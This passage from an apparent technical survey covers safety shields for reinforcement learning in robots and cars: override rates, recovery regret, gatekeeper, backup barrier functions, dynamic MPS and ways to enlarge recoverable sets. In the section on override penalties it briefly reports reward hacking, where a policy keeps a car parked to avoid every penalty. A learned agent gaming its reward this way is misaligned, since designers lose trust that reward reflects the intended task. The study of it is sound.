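The override rate is the share of steps at which the shield intervenes, so it depends on the states the machine visits. It is easy to record, but a high rate does not necessarily mean that the shield is too conservative. When the car started at 40 metres and 8 m/s, the shield overrode seven of nine proposals, each of which would have made a crash unavoidable. The rate can also be zero when performance is poor, as with a car that has learned to stay parked.

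The intervention rate can also change while the shield stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues found that in many of their tasks, MPS intervened more often as training went on. The learned policy was exploring less and heading more directly for the goal, and obstacles blocked the direct route.

### Lost return and recovery regret

The most direct way to measure the lost performance is to compare the return, the total reward over a run, with and without the shield. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight, with a maximum return of 250. The policy's average return was 222 on its own and 200 with a predictive safety filter added after training.

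The filter did not cause all of those 22 points of loss, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure and flying the figure perfectly would have meant leaving it. A fairer comparison would be with the best policy that obeys the limits, but that policy's performance is usually unknown. A small loss can also be misleading, as with the Hopper robot that scored 1,000 points while the shield overrode every step.

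Banerjee and colleagues define a measure of what the backup actions themselves cost, which they call recovery regret:

RR = E[ I(s) · (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π_b(s))) ].

Here I(s) is 1 if the shield hands control to the backup policy π_b in state s, and 0 otherwise. V\*(s) is the best return achievable from s, and Q\*(s, π_b(s)) is the return from taking one backup action and acting optimally afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, and the average E weights the visited states in the same way. V\* and Q\* should refer to policies that stay safe, so that the measure includes only the return lost to a poor backup action and not the return lost to safety itself.

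Suppose a robot could reach a goal worth 100 points in ten steps, and γ is 0.99. Its best return is 100 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4. Standing still for one step delays the goal and reduces the return to 89.5, a regret of 0.9. If the shield keeps the robot standing there forever, the recovery regret is still 0.9, although the robot never reaches the goal and loses the full 90.4.

RR is an average per step, so dividing it by 1 − γ gives the total, here 90.4. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, this total equals the part of the lost return that comes from overridden steps. The rest of the lost return comes from steps where the learned policy was in control and chose badly.

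The regret can't be computed exactly because V\* and Q\* are unknown in any problem that requires learning. A designer can estimate it by sampling states where the shield overrode the learned policy and running a planner twice from each, once with a free choice among safe actions and once with the backup action forced as the first step.

### Finding the cause of frequent overrides

To find out why a shield intervenes so often, the designer can record each rejected proposal and the state in which it occurred, then repeat the check on the same pairs with one setting changed. Running the machine again would lead it to different states, making the rejection counts hard to compare. The tests belong in simulation because some of the changes remove the shield's safety guarantee.

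The designer should set aside rejections that occurred because the check ran out of time, since these indicate a shortage of computing power. For the others, the way the simulated recovery ended helps identify the cause. If it ended in an accident, the likely causes are the backup policy, the uncertainty margin or the moment of switching. If it ended safely but outside the terminal set, the cause is more likely to be the horizon or the terminal set.

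| Change | Likely cause if many proposals now pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer horizon | Recovery takes longer than the shield allows | With three backup steps, the car cannot exceed 6 m/s on an open road |
| Wider terminal set | The machine settles close to the set but not in it | A simulated aircraft only approaches the exact values of a steady turn |
| Stronger backup policy, or an optimiser in its place | A safe recovery exists, but the backup policy does not find it | A car that brakes at −1 may not accelerate at 40 metres and 8 m/s |
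| No uncertainty margin | The allowance for errors rules the action out | The same car brakes fully, but its brakes may deliver only 1.5 m/s² |
| Backup policy takes over a few steps later | Recovery fails now but would work further on | A lorry alongside blocks the backup lane change for two seconds |

The designer should lengthen the horizon first and keep it long during the other tests, because two faults can mask each other. Suppose the backup policy brakes at half strength, the horizon is four steps, and a proposal leaves 31 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The proposal passes only with both full braking and a longer horizon, because full braking takes five steps to stop and half-strength braking needs 50 metres. Kim and colleagues likewise warn that a poor backup policy can mask the benefit of switching later, so the test of later switching is worth repeating after any improvement to the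 backup policy.

If removing the uncertainty margin prevents the overrides, the margin may still be justified. The designer can compare it with the errors measured on the real machine and reduce it only if those errors are consistently smaller than assumed. If none of the changes helps and a broad search finds no safe continuation, the overrides were probably necessary, and the learned policy has to change.

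### What a policy learns under a shield

A shield that is active during training changes the experience from which the policy learns. At 31 metres and 10 m/s, the predictive safety filter replaces every proposed acceleration above −0.8 with −0.8, and MPS replaces all of them with −2. With either shield, the outcome and reward are the same whether the policy proposes +2, +1 or 0. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. An accurate value estimate is the same for every action in this range, so the policy cannot learn from it that accelerating less would be an improvement.

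Some training programs treat a filter that picks the nearest safe action as part of the environment, while others treat it as the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. In an analysis of both approaches, action aliasing did more harm in the second, because the filter's derivative is zero in the direction the policy needs to change. With suitable corrections, the second approach matched or beat the first in a range of tasks.

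The shield can also keep the policy from getting experience it needs. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening, surrounded the goal. Whenever the agent tried to pass through the first opening, the MPS backup policy pushed it back out. The agent therefore learned little about what lay beyond the first wall, and in most runs it still could not get past that wall at the end of training.

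#### Penalties for overrides

The usual remedy for action aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward at each override, often proportional to the squared correction. In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), training on the proposed action with such a penalty worked best. For shields that replace the action outright, as MPS does, training on the replacement action instead of the proposed one made the results worse.

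Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty in the figure-of-eight task. The policies that trained with the filter also started every run from a state that the filter had certified as safe.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
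| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter almost eliminated violations, and the rest occurred because the filter used softened constraints. The gain in return is less certain. The best policy trained with the filter beat the best one trained without it by only 4 points, and individual runs had a standard deviation of about 14. On a real quadrotor, training with the filter raised the average return over five flights from 264 to 316, out of a maximum of 375, but training without the filter and with a penalty for violations reached 312.

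With a small weight, the policy came to depend on the filter and failed badly without it. Removing the shield from such a policy therefore does not show how much the shield reduces performance.

In theory, the penalty should not change the best behaviour, because the policy can propose the action the filter would have substituted, with the same result and no penalty. This also works for MPS, which accepts the backup action when the learned policy proposes it. But policies explore by varying their actions at random, so a heavy penalty discourages them from operating anywhere near the limit of what the shield allows.

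That may explain the lower return at weight 100. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) also reports that larger penalties made the trained policy safer but lowered its return on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that in other tasks the penalty could fail altogether through reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way the designer did not intend, such as keeping a car parked to avoid every penalty.

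### How much of the loss training can recover

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce the performance a policy eventually reaches. The training program needs no safety term or information about the filter, but the filter must be active during both training and use. The theorem does not cover policies that are trained without a filter and given one afterwards, such as the quadrotor policy whose score dropped from 222 points to 200.

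The theorem requires a perfect filter, defined through the viability kernel. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in the kernel. A perfect filter φ always returns a safe action, and it leaves every safe action unchanged. When the policy trains with this filter, the best achievable return from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s')] },

where r is the reward and s' is the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as if the policy chose directly among the safe actions, and because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one solution. So the best return with the filter equals the best return of any policy that never breaks the safety constraint. A policy within ε of the best in training is also within ε of the best safe policy in use.

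Oh and colleagues also assume that training starts inside the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. The training method must converge, which usually requires it to keep trying all the relevant states and actions. The result applies only in the limit of long training, so it is of little use when the shield keeps pushing the agent back from the first opening.

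#### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tasks. The robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall in one task, and drive fast around a circle inside the wall in the other. One of the two filters worked like MPS. It simulated a learned backup policy for up to 100 steps and required the robot to nearly stop. The other filter relied on a learned estimate of safety.

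The simulating filter allowed no violations in five training runs of each task. The filter that used a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than either of the two training methods without a filter. In the goal task, final returns with either filter matched those of the unfiltered methods. In the circle task, the policy trained with the simulating filter earned clearly higher returns than all the others, perhaps because it wasted less training on crashes.

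These results show that a shield can work without measurably reducing performance in tasks where a robot can stop quickly. They do not test the theorem, because neither filter was perfect and the best safe return in these tasks is unknown.

#### Shields with a small recoverable set

The theorem does not cover a shield that recovers from only part of the kernel, because such a shield forbids some safe actions. The proof still works with "safe" replaced by "accepted by the shield", since MPS accepts its own backup action in every recoverable state. Ideal training then finds the best policy the shield permits, which may be far worse than the best safe policy.

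Training under the shield can teach the car with a three-step backup horizon to hold 6 m/s instead of alternating between 4 and 6 m/s. But no amount of training will take it beyond 6 m/s, even when the wall is ten kilometres away and the car could safely go many times faster.

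## Switching later and recovering towards the goal

Training cannot make up for a shield that blocks safe actions, so any further gain has to come from changing the shield. MPS loses performance because it rejects some actions even when continuing the task would be safe, and because the backup action it applies after a rejection is chosen without regard to the task.

Kim and colleagues attribute the first loss to what they call "safety evaluation on backup". The shield tests whether the backup manoeuvre would work immediately after an action, not whether the machine could safely continue.

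Suppose the car is driving at the speed limit of 10 m/s towards a junction in which it must not stop. The junction begins 30 metres ahead and is 20 metres long. The backup policy brakes fully, and the terminal safe set contains the states in which the car is stopped outside the junction. The learned policy would keep the car at 10 m/s.

| Seconds at 10 m/s before braking | Braking starts at (m) | Car stops at (m) | Where |
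|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | Before the junction |
| 1 | 10 | 35 | In the junction |
| 2 | 20 | 45 | In the junction |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | Past the junction |

MPS tests only the one-second case, so it rejects the proposal and brakes. No other learned policy would get the car across either, because an accepted action can move the stopping point forward by at most 18 metres (by accelerating from 8 to 10 m/s), and crossing would require moving it 20 metres in one action. The car therefore waits in front of the junction forever, although driving straight through is safe.

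### Gatekeeper: choosing when to switch

Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, make the moment of switching something the shield can choose. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For a switching time T_S, simulate the learned policy for T_S seconds and then the backup policy for a fixed time T_B.
2. Call this plan valid if every simulated state is safe and the last one is in the terminal safe set.
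3. Try different switching times between zero and a limit T_H, and pick the longest one that gives a valid plan.
4. Commit to that plan. If a later search finds a new valid plan, follow the new one. If not, keep following the old one, including its switch to the backup policy.

The machine starts with a valid plan and replaces it only with another valid plan, so the induction for fail-safe trajectories also applies here. Gatekeeper lets the car cross the junction when T_H is at least three seconds.

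The induction no longer guarantees that the machine is always in a recoverable state. One second into its plan, the car is at 10 metres and 10 m/s, and braking at once would stop it inside the junction. It is safe only because its plan is to keep driving for two more seconds, so a failed search must not trigger the backup policy immediately, as it does in the simplified algorithm that Kim and colleagues print. Switching immediately is harmless while the learned policy and the predictions stay the same, because the rest of the old plan is then a valid candidate and the search will not fail. But if a training update arrives in that second and the new policy would stop at once, the search can fail, and the backup policy would then stop the car in the junction.

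A predictive safety filter could also find the plan to drive through the junction, but it would have to choose a sequence of actions, and its optimization problem would be non-convex because the terminal set lies on both sides of the junction. Gatekeeper searches only over the switching time, which is a single number. With ten candidates, the median computation took 3.4 milliseconds.

Disturbances require two margins instead of one. The first is the radius R of the tube around the plan. The second is r, a bound on the error in the estimated state, and Agrawal and colleagues place the terminal set this much further from danger. Safety doesn't require the second margin, but without it a machine that has drifted slightly inside the terminal set may be too close to danger for any new plan to pass the safety check, and it would stay there forever.

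#### How far the plan is from the best one

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) compares gatekeeper's committed plan with the best safe plan that an optimiser could find. It measures each plan by how far it deviates from what the task controller would do. The committed plan deviates only after the switch. Since no plan's deviation can be less than zero, the committed plan's deviation exceeds the best plan's by at most the amount that builds up after the switch.

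The shield can calculate this bound while the machine runs, but the bound may be loose. If every safe plan has to deviate a lot, the bound is large even when gatekeeper has found the best safe plan.

Agrawal and Panagou tested Gatekeeper on three simulated vehicles flying in formation past 24 forbidden zones. The backup manoeuvre was to join the leader's path, which a planner had already found to be safe, so the guarantee lasts only as long as that path. Gatekeeper needed 3.6 seconds of computation for the whole flight, and the vehicles broke no limits. A general-purpose trajectory optimiser needed 303 seconds, and the vehicles still entered forbidden zones because it sometimes found no feasible plan. They also entered forbidden zones under a barrier method. This was not the backup version described next, and its constraint functions may not have been valid barriers for vehicles with such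 limited controls.

### A barrier along the backup trajectory

The second alternative adjusts the proposed action instead of accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method step by step. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the wall, and let m_B(x) be a similar margin that is zero or positive exactly in the terminal safe set. As before, φ(τ; x) is the state that the backup policy reaches after time τ. The barrier function is the smallest margin along the backup trajectory:

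h(x) = min { min over τ from 0 to T of m(φ(τ; x)), m_B(φ(T; x)) }.

It is zero or positive exactly when x is recoverable. A car that brakes continuously in front of a wall is closest to the wall when it stops. If the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, the distance term is the familiar d − v²/4.

The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left, and not at all when it reaches zero. With α(h) = kh, the condition for the car becomes

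a ≤ −2 + 2kh/v.

At 31 metres and 10 m/s, h is 6. The filter then limits acceleration to at most −0.8 m/s² with k = 1, and −1.4 m/s² with k = 0.5. When h is zero, it requires full braking. A small k also makes the filter intervene early. At 40 metres and 8 m/s, where h is 24, k = 0.5 reduces a proposed acceleration of +2 m/s² to +1 m/s², although accelerating at +2 m/s² for the next second would be safe.

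Because h is a minimum of many functions, it may not be differentiable everywhere. The program therefore imposes the condition separately on the margin at each point of the backup trajectory, which is enough to guarantee the condition on h. In practice, it uses a finite number of points and has to allow for the gaps between them. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, the result is a quadratic program.

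This program always has a solution while the state is recoverable. If the machine applies the backup action, it follows the trajectory the filter has just simulated, so the margin at each future moment on that trajectory has a zero rate of change. This satisfies the conditions at those moments because α of a non-negative margin is not negative, and the machine can carry out the backup action. For the condition at the end of the trajectory, Chen and colleagues assume that α is large enough for the backup policy to satisfy it inside the terminal set.

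The derivatives require a lot of computation. Van Wijk and colleagues note that, for a state with n variables, the filter must integrate n + n² differential equations at every step to calculate how the trajectory responds to a change in the present state. A car model with eight variables needs 72 equations. They propose a version that needs less computation. It mixes the proposed action with the backup action, using the smallest share of the backup action that satisfies the same conditions. Because this share is the only unknown, a formula can give it without a solver. In a simulation much like the car and the wall, this version behaved the same as the quadratic program. An older method that set the share by a fixed function of h made the controls oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

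The junction is even harder to cross with a barrier filter than with MPS. The filter keeps the car in recoverable states at all times, so the point where the car would stop must always lie outside the junction. In continuous time that point cannot jump, so it can never get from one side of the junction to the other.

### What the comparisons prove

Suppose MPS and gatekeeper use the same model, backup policy and terminal safe set, and gatekeeper's search includes a switching time of one step. Then gatekeeper accepts the learned policy's action in every state where MPS accepts it. If MPS accepts the action, running the learned policy for one step and then the backup policy is a valid plan. Gatekeeper checks this plan too, so its longest valid switching time is at least one step, and it lets the learned policy continue. The junction shows that gatekeeper can also accept the action in a state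 where MPS rejects it.

This result compares the two shields one state at a time. Over a whole run, the shields lead the machine to different states, so the result does not prove that gatekeeper will override less often or earn more reward in every task.

The relation to the barrier filter is weaker. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts a state if the barrier filter would leave the action unchanged both there and in all recoverable states nearby. From such a state, the learned policy can run for a short time without correction. The barrier filter keeps the machine recoverable throughout, so switching to the backup policy at the end of that time is valid. This argument can fail at the edge of the region where the filter does nothing, because the filter may have to intervene an instant later. Even inside the region, the proof guarantees only some positive time, which may be shorter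 than the interval between decisions, so an implementation that tests whole steps could still reject the action.

#### The hallway and the highway

Kim and colleagues also compared the three methods in simulation. In the first task, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel down a hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, and the only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. The backup policy drove to the pocket, and the terminal safe set consisted of the pocket and the goal. In the second task, a car followed its lane on a five-lane road. The backup policy moved the car to an empty lane, but the car had to cross a lane where another vehicle was driving.

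| | Barrier filter | MPS | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: task controller in use | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Hallway: computing time per decision | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms |
| Highway: task controller in use | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: computing time per decision | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms |

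In the hallway, MPS and the barrier filter sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Under gatekeeper, the robot hid once, left when a later retreat had become possible, and reached the goal. On the highway, MPS and the barrier filter started lane changes even though the car's own lane was clear. Simulating all the switching times in parallel removes almost all of gatekeeper's extra computing time. The parallel simulation took 1.30 milliseconds in the hallway and 2.97 milliseconds on the highway.

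Each figure averages only five trials, with different starting conditions for the robot or car. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also co-created gatekeeper, and both tasks illustrate the weakness that gatekeeper removes. The results show that this weakness can keep a robot from finishing its task, but not how often this happens in practice. Kim and colleagues add that gatekeeper can behave almost the same as MPS if T_H is too short or the tested switching times are too far apart.

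### Gatekeeper has to predict the learned policy

MPS and the barrier filter need only the learned policy's current action, while gatekeeper also needs the policy's actions over the next few seconds. In both simulations the average switching time was 6 seconds, or 60 decisions in the hallway and 120 on the highway. The task controllers in these simulations were deterministic and designed by hand, so the shield could predict their actions exactly.

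A policy that is still exploring chooses its actions partly at random. At the junction, gatekeeper might simulate and approve a run in which the policy holds 10 m/s for three seconds. If the policy actually holds 10 m/s for the first second but then draws a different action that slows the car to 9 m/s during the next second, braking from there would stop the car at 40 metres, inside the junction.

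The shield can prevent this by storing the simulated actions and carrying out exactly those until a new plan passes. Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm does something similar, since its tracking controller follows the stored plan whatever the planner proposes next. Safety then depends only on predicting the machine and its surroundings, not the policy. Performance suffers when no new plan passes, because the machine carries out decisions the policy made earlier and the policy cannot react to newer observations.

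Training makes this worse, because an update changes the policy in the middle of a plan. The stored plan remains valid, but plans by an inexperienced policy will often end in an accident within seconds. The search would then find only short switching times or none, and gatekeeper would offer little more than MPS when varied experience is most useful for training. Kim and colleagues' simulations do not test this case.

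### Dynamic MPS: planning a better recovery

Dynamic MPS, by Banerjee and colleagues, deals with the second loss, the backup action that ignores the task. It accepts and rejects proposals exactly as MPS does, but after a rejection it plans a replacement:

1. Search for a sequence of actions u₀, …, u_n for which every predicted state x₁, …, x_n is recoverable.
2. Among these, choose the sequence with the largest value of r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{n−1} + γⁿQ(x_n, u_n).
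3. Apply u₀ and start again at the next step. If the search finds no sequence, apply the backup action.

Here r_i is the reward at step i, and Q is the learned policy's estimate of the return from then on. Q lets a plan of a few steps account for what lies further ahead, such as a puddle behind an obstacle that makes one way round worse than the other.

The proof for MPS also applies to dynamic MPS. The first planned action leads to a recoverable state, and if there is no plan, the current state is recoverable, so the backup action is safe. Like the predictive safety filter, dynamic MPS can choose actions between the proposal and the backup. But the predictive filter stays as close as possible to the proposal, even a poor one, while dynamic MPS searches for the most reward.

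With three backup steps and distance travelled as the reward, dynamic MPS lets the car hold 6 m/s on an open road, as the predictive filter does. The car still cannot go faster or cross the junction, because every planned state has to be recoverable.

During training, the program records each rejected action with a large penalty, then records the planned action with the reward it earned. The learned policy can therefore imitate good recoveries as well as learn what to avoid.

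#### The regret bound

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the recovery regret, the return lost by taking the shield's replacement action instead of the best one, is at most of order γⁿ. Let B be the largest error in Q at states n steps away, and let ε be the amount by which the search falls short of the best plan. Replacing Q by the true value changes the score of any plan by at most Bγⁿ. The true value of the chosen plan is therefore at least its score minus Bγⁿ. That score is at least the score of the truly best plan minus ε, which in turn is at least the best possible return minus Bγⁿ. So the regret at each overridden step is at most

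2Bγⁿ + ε,

and ε goes to zero as the search tries more and more plans.

The middle step of this proof compares the chosen plan with the best safe plan, so the search must be able to choose that plan. It cannot if the plan passes through states from which the backup policy cannot recover. When the car holds 6 m/s on the open road, planning further ahead does not change how much it loses by not accelerating. The theorem is correct if "best" means the best policy that stays within the recoverable states.

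The bound also falls slowly. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, planning five steps ahead reduces it by only about 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. For a short plan, the accuracy of Q probably matters more than the factor γⁿ.

#### Results on 13 benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated tasks, with five training runs for each and a planning horizon of five steps. Five tasks had no moving obstacles, and neither version of MPS needed any overrides on them by the end of training. The other eight combined four arrangements of moving obstacles or rotating walls with two kinds of robot, one that could accelerate in any direction and one that steered with two driven wheels. The table gives the number of overrides and the return per run after training for some of these eight tasks and the average of all eight.

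| Task | Overrides: MPS | Overrides: dynamic MPS | Return: MPS | Return: dynamic MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One rotating wall, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick rotating walls, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
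| Average of all eight | 90.4 | 21.3 | 7.3 | 11.9 |

The averages of 24.7 and 124.1 overrides in the paper's text do not match its table, although the 76% reduction in its introduction does. The benefit varies widely. With one rotating wall, there was almost nothing to improve, while with two thick walls, MPS kept pushing the robot back from the first opening. More than half of the remaining overrides under dynamic MPS come from the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles.

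In one task without moving obstacles, an obstacle stood between the robot and the goal. Neither method needed overrides at the end, but dynamic MPS had a return of 20.2 and ordinary MPS had −1.8. The policy trained with ordinary MPS had probably learned to avoid overrides by staying away from the obstacle, and so from the goal. Three standard training methods without a shield had negative returns in all eight tasks with moving obstacles, because heavy penalties for collisions led their policies to avoid the goal too.

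#### The cost of planning

The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. It examined about 1,000 states per decision and took 0.4 seconds on average, four times the interval between decisions in Kim and colleagues' hallway, though Banerjee and colleagues used unoptimised Python on a single processor core. The planner runs only after a rejection, and less often as the policy improves. If a plan is not ready in time, the shield can apply the backup action, which is safe.

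The computation needed to search the tree grows exponentially with its depth. In the task with two thick walls and free acceleration, a horizon of nine steps gave faster learning than five but the same final performance, and a horizon of one step did not work. The method also requires an exact, deterministic model. Banerjee and colleagues expect that the repeated simulations of statistical MPS could extend it to random disturbances, but the shield would then need many simulations for each of the 1,000 states in the tree.

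## Enlarging the set of recoverable states

Dynamic MPS finds better recoveries but still keeps the machine within the recoverable states. To let the machine do more, the designer has to make more states recoverable, up to the limit of the viability kernel.

The recoverable states meet both requirements for a terminal safe set: they are all safe and, as the proof for MPS showed, the backup policy keeps the system inside them. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for continuous time. A designer can therefore use the recoverable states as a new terminal set and repeat the construction. With the standstill states as the terminal set, three braking steps make the car recoverable at up to 6 m/s. If those recoverable states become the terminal set, three more steps extend the limit to 12 m/s. Simulating six steps with the original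 terminal set would give the same result, so as long as the backup policy stays the same, enlarging the terminal set this way only shortens the simulation. If the policy brakes at −1, the car needs v²/2 metres to stop however often the designer repeats the construction. To make states recoverable that would not be so at any horizon, the designer needs a different backup policy or new terminal states from outside this construction.

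### An escape lane and a second backup policy

Suppose an escape lane runs beside the road and continues past the wall. The car can steer into the lane at up to 8 m/s if it is at least 11 metres from the wall. The terminal safe set now also contains the states in which the car is stopped in the escape lane. A second backup policy brakes the car to 8 m/s, steers it into the lane and stops it there.

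At 42 metres and 10 m/s, the learned policy proposes +2, which would take the car to 31 metres and 12 m/s. The first policy fails there because braking to a standstill takes 36 metres. The second policy needs 20 metres to slow to 8 m/s, which leaves the 11 metres it needs for steering, so the shield can accept the proposal. The first policy is still useful at 4 metres and 4 m/s, where the car can stop but is too close to the wall to steer into the lane.

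A state is now recoverable if at least one of the policies can recover from it. To keep the guarantee, the shield has to store the policy that passed the check and use it at the next override. It may switch to another policy only after simulating that policy's successful recovery from the current state. The proof is the usual induction. If policy j can recover from the current state and acts, it can also recover from the next state. If the shield accepts a proposal instead, its check has found a policy that can recover from the next state, and the shield stores that policy.

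A shield that always falls back on plain braking would break this rule. If the car starts 31 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, both policies brake for two seconds and bring it to 11 metres and 8 m/s. The second policy then steers, while plain braking takes the car to 4 metres and 6 m/s and then into the wall.

### Training the additional policy

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) describes RLBUS, first released in 2023, which is a barrier filter with several backup policies. Each designed policy has its own small terminal set. RLBUS adds a neural network that acts outside these sets, and control shifts gradually to the designed policy near each one. Inside the sets the designed policies have full control, so even an untrained network cannot invalidate them.

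The network's reward is the smallest safety margin along a simulated recovery, including the margin at the end. The filter already computes these recoveries, so obtaining them as training data takes no extra computation. Rabiee and Safari update the network only between runs, which avoids the danger of the backup policy changing during a recovery. They also reduce the number of differential equations needed to compute derivatives from n + n² per policy to 2n.

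When several backup policies would work, RLBUS may mix their actions in proportion to their margins. A mixture of braking and steering could be a poor action, but the proof does not rely on the mixture. When the state reaches the edge of the region where mixing is allowed, the filter picks one policy that still has a margin and follows it until the state returns to that edge.

Rabiee and Safari tested RLBUS on a simulated pendulum whose reward was highest when it leaned 0.8 radians from upright. Neither of the two designed policies could recover from that angle. After 100 training runs, the network could recover from it, and the task policy earned more reward than with the designed policies alone. Neither shielded version broke a safety limit during training.

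#### Splitting the robust invariant set

Li and colleagues also train a recovery network, but for a system with disturbances. They split the largest robust invariant set into a small target set, for which a designed controller is enough, and the remaining states, from which the system must reach the target without an accident. Let c(x) ≤ 0 describe the safe states and l(x) ≤ 0 the target set. The second part then consists of the states outside the target where V(x) ≤ 0, with

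V(x) = max{ c(x), min{ l(x), min over u of max over w of V(x') } },

where u is the action, w the disturbance and x' the next state. The outer maximum rules out unsafe states. The inner minimum lets the system either be in the target already or continue towards it against the worst disturbance.

One network learns the recovery policy, a second learns the most harmful disturbances, and a third estimates V. At run time, the shield simulates a recovery with the first network and then uses convex optimisation to find a feedback controller that keeps every possible deviation within the limits. The shield does not rely on the estimate of V. If the optimiser finds no such controller, the system follows the last plan that passed and then switches to the designed controller.

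This is the network that could recover from nearly all of the pendulum's viability kernel in the comparison described earlier. The check took an average of 0.14 seconds, while robust predictive control, which has to optimise the path as well as the feedback, took 5.2 seconds. A version of robust predictive control that only tested whether a plan existed still took 4.4 seconds. The pendulum's time step was 0.05 seconds, so even the 0.14-second check would have to run almost three times as fast to finish within one step.

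### One controller to arrive and another to stay

MPS has used separate controllers to reach the terminal set and to stay in it since Bastani's first version. In the standard backup barrier method, one controller does both. It must keep the system in the terminal set without reaching actuator limits there, so the designer often has to choose a gentle controller, which may be too slow to recover from states further away.

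van Wijk and colleagues use a separate expanding controller outside the terminal set and blend it smoothly into the holding controller near the edge. Barrier filters need the smooth transition because they differentiate the simulated recovery. Inside the terminal set, the combined controller is the same as the holding controller, so the set remains invariant and the proof for the recoverable states still applies.

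In one example, a mass moves along a line between two position limits. Raising the recovery gains to 30 times the holding gains made the recoverable set considerably larger, as did using a controller close to the fastest possible one. A badly chosen expanding controller adds no states to the set and may lose some from which the original controller could recover. Keeping the two controllers as separate backup policies avoids that loss.

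The gains can also change while the machine runs. The filter treats them as extra state variables and adjusts them in the direction that moves the end of the simulated recovery deeper into the terminal set. The same safety conditions apply to these adjustments, so the current state remains recoverable with the new gains. In a simulated quadrotor landing, the standard method stopped far from the goal, the fixed expanding controller got much closer, and only the adaptive version reached it.

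### Computing a larger terminal set offline

Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, compute a larger terminal set and a controller for it together. They start from a small terminal set B with a known holding policy, and search for a controller k, a level γ and a function V(t, x). Let Ω_t be the set of states with V(t, x) ≤ γ. The search imposes these conditions for t from 0 to a fixed time T₁:

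- Under k, V does not increase anywhere in Ω_t, so a system that starts in Ω₀ is in Ω_t after time t.
- Ω_{T₁} lies inside B.
- Ω₀ contains only safe states, and includes B and every later Ω_t.
- In every Ω_t, k respects the limits on the actions.

The new terminal set is Ω₀. Its backup policy uses k outside B and the old holding policy inside B. Under this policy, a system that starts in Ω₀ never leaves it. If the system starts in B, the holding policy keeps it there. If it starts elsewhere in Ω₀, k keeps it in the sets Ω_t, all of which lie in Ω₀, until it enters B, no later than time T₁.

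As in the search for an ellipsoid described earlier, a computer checks the conditions by writing polynomials as sums of squares. The problem is not convex because it contains products of unknowns, such as V and k. The computer therefore alternates between fixing V to find a better k and a larger γ, and fixing k and γ to improve V. The resulting set may not be the largest possible.

Chun and colleagues simulate two examples, and in both the plots show a visibly larger recoverable set. The first is much like the car and the wall. Its original backup policy already brakes as hard as possible, so a longer simulation would also have enlarged the recoverable set, and could have extended it to the whole viability kernel. The second is the sideways motion of a quadrotor, with four state variables, where the filter let the original controller act only slightly longer. As in Bastani's cart-pole calculation,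 a polynomial replaces the sine, here with an error of a few millionths in the permitted range. Chun and colleagues leave larger systems to future work.

### Remembering recoverable states

A shield can also extend its terminal set while the machine runs. If the car's shield has established that the car can stop from 9 metres at 6 m/s, a later simulated recovery can end at that state. A simulation that starts from 36 metres at 12 m/s then needs three steps instead of six.

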